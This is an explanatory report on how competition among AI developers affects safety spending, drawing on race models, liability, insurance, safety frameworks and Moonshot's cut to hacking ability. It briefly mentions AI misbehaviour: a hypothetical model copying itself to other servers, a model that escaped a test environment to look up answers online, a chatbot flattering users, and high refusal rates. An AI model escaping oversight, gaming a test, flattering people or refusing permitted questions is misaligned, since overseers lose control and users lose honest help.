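The Accord's audits could still make the race less dangerous by raising safety effort, although developers would offset part of the gain by racing faster, as in the earlier example of a larger safety share. In that example, a common rule that also limited research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 54 percent to 4 percent. If audits instead helped safety researchers learn more from the same computing power, the faster race would undo 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Gan doesn't model the audits,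 so the verdict is about what the Accord leaves out rather than how well its controls work.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the effect of safety research on the danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. The chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race should be higher than that, since the surveys also cover futures without such a race. But if that chance were below about 12 percent, developers in the model would not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest.

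The importance of the contest is also partly an assumption, since nobody has measured the right value of *κ*. Gan supposes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses *κ* to produce that result. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest by default. If an early arrival mattered half as much, research would fall to 8 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, research would take 95 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 percent.

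The model's main limit for studying safety investment is that Gan fixes the share of computing power each developer spends on safety at 5 percent, both in the race and under the common rule. Delay is the only form of safety investment in the model that responds to competition, so the 18 and 69 months are not evidence that rivals cut their safety budgets.

Developers in the model also can't change pace along the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds that knowledge. Two equally capable firms both pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, and both race if they are far ahead, presumably because safety would then take too long to catch up. Firms that can react to each other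 may therefore hold back without a common rule, though as Gan notes, this becomes harder when they can hide their capabilities. Firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can.

### Why helping a somewhat safer developer can backfire

If a close race is dangerous, a government might try to help the most careful developer pull ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied this policy in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, using a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. A disaster harms every developer, and those that lose the race get nothing.

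Cheaper computing power for everyone can lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and a developer doubles both budgets. If stronger systems are no harder to keep safe, odds of 10 to 1 against a disaster improve to about 14 to 1. If twice the performance makes the odds four times worse for the same safety spending, they fall to about 7 to 1, even though the developer has doubled its safety budget.

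A subsidy for one developer also changes what its rivals do. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers that were alike except that one thought a disaster would do more harm. When the more worried developer got cheaper computing power, its rival cut safety to keep up, and the worried developer's own precautions couldn't always make up for that cut. In many cases, it was safer to subsidise the less worried developer. The subsidy gave it a comfortable advantage, so it could spend more on safety, and its more worried rival was reluctant to cut safety in response.

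Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern when the developers disagreed about how hard safety is to achieve and only the winner could cause a disaster. Subsidising the developer that thought safety was harder was the better choice if the other was wildly overconfident. If they disagreed only a little, the subsidy often made a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues conclude that intuitions from extreme cases are a poor guide to moderate ones.

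An enormous subsidy avoids the problem because it leaves rivals barely able to compete, so the subsidised developer can win while maintaining a high level of safety. This works only if the developer values performance solely as a way to win. If it also valued a stronger system for its own sake, it might spend the subsidy on building one. The results apply to commercial developers that invest in safety to keep their winnings, and are not evidence against a public project that puts safety first, such as the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider.

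These findings come from computer calculations for selected values, mostly with two developers, and are not general proofs. Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so a subsidy cannot attract a new rival or drive out an existing one.

### What it means to add a developer

The models disagree about numbers partly because a new developer is a different thing in each of them.

| Model | What a new developer brings | Whose system can cause the catastrophe | Effect on risk |
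|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own randomly drawn capability | The winner's | Usually rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing new; it takes part of a fixed pool | That of the firm that reaches AGI | Rises |
| Gan, main version | Its own computing power, with total danger unchanged at a given pace | Any developer's | Rises |
| Gan, alternative version | Its own computing power and its own danger | Any developer's | Rises in the cases calculated |
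| Polborn | Its own technology | The least careful developer's | Falls after the second developer |

In the simplified race, adding developers raises the risk of catastrophe even when the pool of resources is not fixed. If each newcomer brings as many resources as each of the first two developers had, going from two developers to six raises the chance of catastrophe from 21 to 29 percent. The risk rises because each developer is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

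Whether the developers' risks are independent matters more. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five, even if none becomes less careful. Jensen and colleagues assume independent risks in the main version of their model. In Polborn's model, all developers face the same unknown threshold. If one system is safe at a given level of restriction, every system at that level is safe, so an equally careful newcomer adds no danger.

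## How competition can raise spending on safety

If some customers will pay more for a safer system, a developer can use safety to win business from its rivals, and stronger competition may give it more reason to try. The race models described so far include no such customers. The argument draws on an old dispute among economists about whether competition makes firms innovate.

### Monopoly and innovation

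Large firms with market power can be excellent innovators, as Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). They can pay for research departments and long-range plans, and they have some protection while a new product gains customers. If rivals could copy every new product perfectly and at once, few firms would develop one. Schumpeter compared patents and similar restraints on competition to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster. One example was the Aluminum Company of America, which economists of the time usually called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell by about 91 percent after adjusting for inflation, and its output rose from 30 tons to 103,400.

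A firm without rivals still has to worry about future ones. Schumpeter wrote that this kind of competition "disciplines before it attacks". He also expected large firms to make innovation routine, but Langlois (2026) thinks he was wrong, because calculation cannot replace practical knowledge of what customers might want and which technologies a firm could combine.

A monopolist also has less to gain from an invention, because the new profits partly replace profits it already earns. Arrow showed this in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) for inventions that make a product cheaper to produce. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $60 to $40. Nobody buys at $100, and each dollar off the price brings one more sale. A monopolist's profit would rise from $400 to $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it. If many firms compete instead,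 they sell 40 units at $60, and an inventor can earn $800 by charging them a royalty of $20 a unit.

This comparison assumes that the inventor can collect the whole royalty. Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention. He expected private firms to neglect basic research most of all, because they can profit from its results only by keeping them from others. Research on controlling advanced AI has the same problem, as noted earlier.

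Improving safety is also more like improving a product than making the same product more cheaply, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse for new products. In one of its models, a monopolist gains more from a new product than a firm facing one rival does, but only if the new product is of higher quality than the old one. The monopolist can keep selling the old version and set both prices together, whereas a rival left with the old version would cut its price to keep customers.

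### The inverted U

Competition may encourage innovation up to a point and discourage it after that. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this pattern in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by counting the firms' patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, where profit is counted after the cost of capital and divided by sales. An industry with a 10 percent margin therefore scores 0.9, and one with no margin scores 1.

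Innovation was highest at a score of about 0.95, close to the median. On the fitted curve, an industry with a 10 percent margin has about 37 percent less innovation than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1 percent margin has about 31 percent less.

Innovation can also change the level of competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition for other reasons, including the Thatcher-era privatizations and the European single market, and the curve hardly changed. They found the same shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. The evidence on research spending, which is more relevant to safety investment, is thus weaker than the evidence on patents.

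In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are to each other. Suppose an industry has two firms. If one is ahead, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 4 when competition is mild and 1 when it is fierce. A level firm that gets ahead gains 6 under mild competition and 9 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it try harder, which is called the escape-competition effect. A firm that is behind gains 4 by catching up under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it try less hard.

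Competition also affects how many industries have evenly matched firms and how many have a leader and a laggard. When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly and matched firms are slow to pull ahead, so most industries are evenly matched and more competition increases innovation. When it is fierce, most industries have a leader and a discouraged laggard, so more competition reduces innovation overall. Consistent with this account, productivity gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was higher and steeper in industries whose firms were close in productivity.

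The leading AI developers are close in capability, at least in their public models, so the escape-competition effect should be strong among them. It is harder to tell which side of the peak they are on. Several have made large losses because they spend ahead of expected revenue, so their profit margins are a poor measure of competition. The theory also fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a leader has no reason to innovate, because its rival automatically copies its previous technology whenever it advances, but frontier developers keep innovating when they are ahead.

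### When the innovation is a safer product

The patents in this study covered inventions of every kind. A developer that wants to escape competition will choose whichever improvement wins the most business for the money, which may be speed or a lower price rather than safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's paper on insurance for frontier AI, reviews economic research on when firms compete on safety.

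Firms compete hardest on safety when customers can easily switch between products. A small safety advantage wins many customers, and firms may spend more on safety than the benefit to society justifies. When products are very different, firms behave more like monopolists and spend less on safety. Many businesses can replace one language model with another fairly easily, which favors competition on safety among AI developers.

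Other findings in Trout's review suggest that competition can lower spending on safety. Customers who cannot see how safe a product is can rely on the developer's reputation, but reputation becomes less effective as rivals multiply or their products become more alike. Safety research also has large fixed costs. Suppose a research program costs $100 million and each customer would pay $2 for the improvement. A single developer with 100 million customers would earn $200 million from it. If five developers shared those customers equally, a developer that ran the program would earn only $40 million from its own customers and would need to win enough customers from rivals to cover the rest of the cost. It would win few if rivals could copy the improvement.

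### A formula for the two effects of competition

A simple formula, invented for illustration along with its numbers, can combine these influences. A developer chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete safety. The amounts below are in billions of dollars for complete safety, and each is proportional to the safety level.

- *b* is the extra revenue from customers who value safety.
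- *h* is the expected harm that safety prevents, and *L* is the share of that harm the developer would have to bear.
- *d* is the income the developer loses through delay.
- *k* determines how quickly the cost of safety work rises. A safety level of *s* costs ½*ks*², so each step costs more than the one before.

The developer adds safety until the next step costs as much as it brings in. It therefore chooses

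*s* = (*b* + *Lh* − *d*)/*k*,

or the nearest possible level if the result is below 0 or above 1. With *k* and *h* both at 10, it makes these choices:

| Situation | *b* | *L* | *d* | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Competition doubles the reward from customers | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Competition also makes delay costly | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Delay is costlier still | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 |
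| Customers cannot see the safety work | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Customers cannot see it, and delay is costly | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

If *L* stays the same, competition raises safety when it increases *b* by more than *d*, and lowers safety when it increases *d* by more. In the table, doubling the reward from customers adds 2 to *b*, so competition lowers safety if it also adds more than 2 to *d*, the cost of delay.

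When customers cannot see the safety work, *b* is zero and doubling it changes nothing. The developer chooses 0.1 however many rivals it has, as long as they don't increase its losses from delay. Some safeguards have a negative *b*, such as those that make a model refuse harmless requests. If competition makes customers quicker to leave over such refusals, the developer chooses a weaker safeguard.

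Competition can therefore increase a developer's total safety spending while reducing its protection against catastrophe. Suppose a developer does some safety work that customers can see and some that they cannot. It initially chooses a level of 0.3 for the visible work, which costs $450 million, and 0.1 for the hidden work, which costs $50 million. Competition then doubles the reward for visible safety and adds a delay penalty of 1 to hidden work. The developer raises its spending on visible work to $1.25 billion and stops doing hidden work, so its total safety budget grows from $500 million to $1.25 billion.

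### Ordinary accidents and catastrophes

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are, and gives an AI example of each kind:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows faulty advice from a model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

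Trout expects competition to lead developers to spend more on preventing frequent accidents that harm their customers, but not on preventing rare catastrophes. People who aren't customers can't pressure developers by refusing to buy, so their protection has to depend more on liability.

A start-up that is losing money has a further reason to neglect the risk of catastrophe. Trout cites a model in which firms take too little care if their main risk of bankruptcy is poor profits, but may take more care than is efficient if it is accident claims. An AI start-up is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by causing a catastrophe, so competing to survive can make it neglect that risk even more.

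A catastrophe caused by one developer could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, so every developer has a reason to want the others to be careful. But each can leave the spending on safety to its rivals. The danger grows with the number of developers even when all of them have good intentions, because any one of them might wrongly conclude that its system is safe and release it.

### Disclosure: letting customers reward safety

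If disclosure made hidden safety work visible and customers valued it, *b* might rise from 0 to 2. In the formula, the developer would then raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.3. Competition could raise it further by doubling *b*, which would have had no effect when *b* was 0.

Customers may not believe a developer's claims about its own product, but an insurer is more credible because it loses money if it misjudges the risk. Trout describes a growing market in which insurers such as Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla AI cover failures of AI products. So far these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers.

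Disclosure helps less when the harm falls on outsiders. If a hospital learns that one model is less likely to help a terrorist, choosing that model benefits the hospital hardly more than it benefits anyone else. The hospital may still choose it on principle, and the idea of a race to the top relies partly on such choices. Disclosure can also raise *L*, because it gives courts evidence of what a developer knew and did.

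### Liability and the limit of what a firm can pay

Liability can increase safety even when customers can't see the safety work. In the formula, raising *L* from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the safety level of this hidden work from 0.1 to 0.5. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause to others. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* recommends treating frontier development like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Under this rule, called strict liability, a developer pays for the harm even if it was not negligent.

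However, a developer cannot pay more than it has, which limits *L* most for catastrophes. A company with $100 billion can pay for a thousand accidents a year that cost $10 million each, so the law can raise *L* as high as 1. A 1 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has the same expected harm, $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion. Its expected payment is therefore at most $1 billion a year, and *L* cannot exceed 0.1. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get, as Noema points out. *L* is lower still if the government would rescue the company or pay for the emergency response.

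Trout asked whether the main developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise more money. These judgments are based on company finances from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. A developer that has grown since then could raise $20 billion more easily, but after a trillion-dollar catastrophe, investors would probably lose confidence in the company just when it needed their money.

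In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to get around this limit by having courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm done, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If a model escaped from a test and did $5 million of damage, the developer would pay for that damage and also for the risk that the same failure could have been far worse. It would pay while it still had the money, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to prevent such failures.

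This approach depends on a smaller accident happening first. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepts this objection in the forum discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes making the size of the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. Developers would then pay the most for small accidents whose prevention does the most to prevent large ones.

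### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay every year for the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a developer had a 2 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, a fair premium would be $400 million. Halving the risk would save it $200 million a year, even if the accident never happened. That saving could influence managers who ignore unlikely disasters or expect to have left before one occurs. A notice for a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026) describes a plan that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

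Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout notes that fair premiums alone would not remove the pressure to be first, because a developer would still weigh safety against the same rewards for speed. Insurers can do more by inspecting developers, setting safety rules, paying for research or refusing cover. An insurer that covers several rivals has no stake in which one wins, so it has no reason to give up safety for speed.

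Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, sold by one specialist insurer that the developers would ideally own together. The developers would share the cost of safety research and have a financial interest in one another's behavior. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has a professional interest in the subject.

The American nuclear industry is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Their jointly owned insurer requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. But the operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer before the accident, so insurance by itself was not enough. The $20 billion limit is also a serious problem for AI, since it would cover only 2 percent of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

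Neither liability nor insurance makes a developer pay for the pressure it puts on its rivals. A developer that catches up with the frontier raises *d* in the formula for everyone else, and the leaders may respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil, in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, considers it neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the newcomer liable for the resulting harm.

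## Competing for staff and customers by being safer

Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and researchers can judge safety work that customers never see. A developer known for careful practices may hire people its rivals also wanted, and the rivals may then copy those practices. Supporters of this idea call the process a "race to the top."

### Amodei's argument

The idea's best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can lower the risk from the whole industry by building AI carefully, because other companies will copy what it does. He thinks careful developers should show that responsible practices are possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than rush to finish before careless ones. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the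 bottom, and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it.

Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" in September 2023, when it published the industry's first safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards. The framework required Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under such a rule, a developer that finishes its safety work sooner can train its next model sooner, and if every developer adopted one, each would have to solve its safety problems to keep competing. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, which weakens this incentive.

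Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise other companies' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field. A company that isn't leading still has some influence. He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Even a very careful developer adds some danger, so to avoid raising the total risk, the example it sets has to make rivals safer by at least as much. Suppose four developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the chance of at least one 34 percent. If a fifth joins with a 4 percent chance and nobody else changes, the total rises to 37 percent. If its example brings each of the others down to 8 percent, the total falls to 31 percent. The total stays at 34 percent if the others each drop to about 9 percent. If the newcomer also makes the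 others race faster, its example has to offset that added risk too.

Amodei's view that Anthropic's record validates the strategy is hard to test because nobody can observe how dangerous the industry would be without the company. The separate ways one developer's safety work might influence another's are easier to examine.

### Recruits who explain why they turned a company down

Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

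A developer could match a rival's safety practice for purely commercial reasons. If the practice costs $10 million a year and losing a researcher costs $2 million, adopting it saves money when it prevents more than five departures a year. Recruits can also favor developers that do research on controlling advanced AI, which customers hardly notice.

The evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own account of his hiring, and he benefits if Anthropic is seen as a responsible employer. The practices that attract recruits may have nothing to do with safety, and rivals can respond by offering more money. But staff can also press for caution after they join. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear their companies' unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

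### Customers who want safer products

Amodei says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers. The effect is easiest to see when a fault annoys users. In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had started flattering them excessively, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised some fixes that same day. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) uses this response as an example of competitive pressure that improves safety. Anthropic had its own trustworthiness problem at the time, and Adler expected that whichever company found a fix first would pressure the other to follow.

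Amodei's argument rests on general experience rather than direct evidence that businesses pay for safety, such as a higher price for a safer but otherwise equal model or a contract awarded because of a safety test. A Fortune profile of Anthropic makes the commercial case under the heading "Safety leads to sales" and says the company has established itself as "the AI company for business".

Anthropic's sales are hard to interpret, though. Time's *Inside Anthropic* describes a company with a reputation as the most cautious developer that also sells one of the most advanced models. A business that chooses Claude may care only about how advanced it is. Anthropic seems to have expected customers to worry that caution would restrict its products. When it announced its framework in 2023, it assured them that the framework would not change current uses of Claude or make its products less available.

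There is also some indirect evidence that most buyers don't insist on proof of safety. Writing about Chinese developers, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6 percent (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. Developers would probably have published many more reports if large customers had refused to buy without one. Customers may still reward reliability, which they can partly judge without a report.

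### Methods that rivals can copy

When competitors copy a developer's safety methods, the developer earns less from its safety research. But Amodei sees copying as the reason to publish a method, because it makes the whole industry safer. A developer that wants to stay ahead on safety then has to keep producing new methods.

The best example so far concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that requirement, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. It began using them in May 2025. In a review of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Developers have to build and run classifiers, so adopting them is better evidence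 of safety investment than publishing a similar policy document would be. However, Anthropic does not name the companies or show that they acted because of its example.

### Public reports and tests of rivals' models

Amodei also expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of AI. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and assesses the overall risk.

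In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund find that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed with a model in as structured a way as Anthropic does. They hope others will adopt the practice. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

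Anthropic went further in September, when Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps for the industry.

Rivals can also check each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

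Anthropic's favorable result for OpenAI's o3 is especially credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor. But the tests required little sacrifice from either company. They delayed no launches, because both companies had already released the models, and neither company had to fix what the other found.

### How safety frameworks spread

Supporters of the race to the top most often cite the spread of safety frameworks. The sequence also shows how closely governments were involved:

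| Date | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading developers make voluntary safety commitments | The White House obtains the commitments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework on the 19th | Britain asks developers to describe their safety policies |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is preparing a framework | Britain publishes the developers' replies before its AI Safety Summit |
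| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework on the 18th | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul on the 21st |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework | The Seoul deadline arrives with a summit in Paris |

Anthropic states in its review that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Meta took 17 months, which leads Adler to remark that if this is a race to the top, it is not very fast.

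METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the first three safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024). By March 2025, it had counted twelve, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia (METR, 2025).

### Rivalry, government pressure and shared advisers

OpenAI clearly had Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in mind. Five weeks after Anthropic published it, OpenAI (2023) explained that it would call its own policy a Preparedness Framework instead, because a model can become much more capable through better algorithms without any large increase in scale. Williams and Freund find that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

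But OpenAI wrote that explanation for the British government. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the Technology Secretary had asked for the companies' policies the month before. The request covered nine areas, and the list in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) begins with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI therefore had a rival with a framework when the government also wanted to see one from OpenAI.

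VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* linked the December release to a third influence, the criticism of OpenAI after its board fired Altman and then reinstated him. OpenAI was already preparing the framework when that crisis began in November, so the crisis could have affected the timing or some of the contents, but not the original decision to create it.

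The two companies also had advisers in common. Anthropic credited the idea to ARC Evals, which later became METR, and thanked it for help with the framework. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cites a framework by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals as an inspiration, along with emerging government policy. Christiano and Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI earlier. Both companies could therefore have adopted similar policies even if neither had felt much pressure from the other.

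The government deadline best explains why the later companies published their frameworks. Meta competed for more than a year with companies that had frameworks before publishing its own in the month of the Paris summit. OpenAI had published its framework five months before the Seoul summit, but its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) still presented the framework as progress on promises to governments.

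Government pressure had limits too. Under the Seoul commitments, described in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below their own thresholds, but the promises were voluntary. Three of the sixteen companies already had frameworks, and seven others later published one. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had no framework for severe risks from the remaining six: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

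Anthropic and its advisers probably supplied the template, and governments gave most of the later companies a reason to copy it by a certain date. A careful developer still has some influence over its rivals this way, because officials can more easily ask for something once one company has shown that it is possible. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt policies like its own. Williams and Freund observe that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

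### A copied document and a copied expense

The main objection is that copying or writing a framework takes far less money and time than building the safeguards it describes, so two companies with similar documents may spend very different amounts on safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, but even a perfect score would not show how many people a company employs to carry out its framework.

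Anthropic replies that its framework changed what the company did by making certain safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed staff to develop the classifiers faster than they otherwise would have. A public framework also gives employees, journalists and officials something to hold a company to, and this matters more now that some laws require developers to publish one. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the reply is convincing for its own classifiers, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that wrote its framework to meet a deadline.

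A safeguard's cost also limits how far it can spread this way. Anthropic calls the cost of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons reasonable, and was willing to pay it without waiting for rivals. It doubts that one company could do the same for the safeguards that more capable models will need. Protection against theft by the most capable intelligence services, for example, is not currently possible and would probably require government help. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it works better, but only if it can do so at a similar cost.

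Adler raises a different objection, that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. He therefore wants legal minimum standards alongside the race to the top. His objection matters most if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, because eleven careful developers would then do little to reduce the risk from a twelfth that ignored their example.

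### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a sacrifice that is easier to measure. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, while trying to keep the model's general coding skills. Moonshot cannot withdraw an open-weight model or reliably monitor its use, and it did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

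Moonshot measured the effect with a test in which models find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

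The cuts lowered the score of Moonshot's model on this test by 9.5 percentage points, which put it behind DeepSeek's model instead of ahead. But they undid only a sixth of the improvement since Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot invested in safety and still released a model that solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor, so the danger from misuse probably rose.

The commercial cost was probably smaller than the drop in the score suggests, because most customers don't need a model that can attack software. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test closer to ordinary work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Moonshot also improved a kind of safety that customers notice. The share of false claims on its own stress test fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent.

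Moonshot had several reasons to be careful besides competition. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August its previous model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. China also proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, but only a week before the release, so Moonshot had presumably already decided what to train the model on, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

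Other Chinese developers took similar steps at about the same time. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure within China, where officials have announced plans for AI legislation. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework on METR's list. It still carried out security reviews and then released its GLM 5.3 model in stages. Counting frameworks can therefore understate safety work as well as overstate it.

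## When a rival's lead or a rival's release changes the incentive

When a rival pulls ahead or releases a new model, a developer can hurry to catch up or hold back and watch what happens. Several economists and political scientists have modelled when each response benefits the developer. Their answers depend mainly on what the developer loses by coming second and what it can learn by waiting.

### Leaders, laggards and ties

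In the basic race model, rivals that know each other's capabilities take the most risk when those capabilities are equal. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a tie can be safer than a gap if the rivals can wait.

In their model, two states race to be first to use a new technology, such as an autonomous weapon, to gain a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. In every period it can wait, use the strongest version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Stronger versions improve a state's chance of winning but carry a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. The payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster, and −*e* for losing, where *e* is the enmity between the two states.

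In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles by using its crude technology now, it has a 19 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 percent chance of losing anyway. The gamble therefore gives it a 30 percent chance of avoiding defeat, through either victory or disaster, and is worthwhile if 0.30 times its enmity, *e*, is more than 0.11. The laggard gambles at an enmity of 0.9 but waits at 0.3. If the chance of winning were only 1 percent and the risk of disaster were the same, it would wait even at 0.9.

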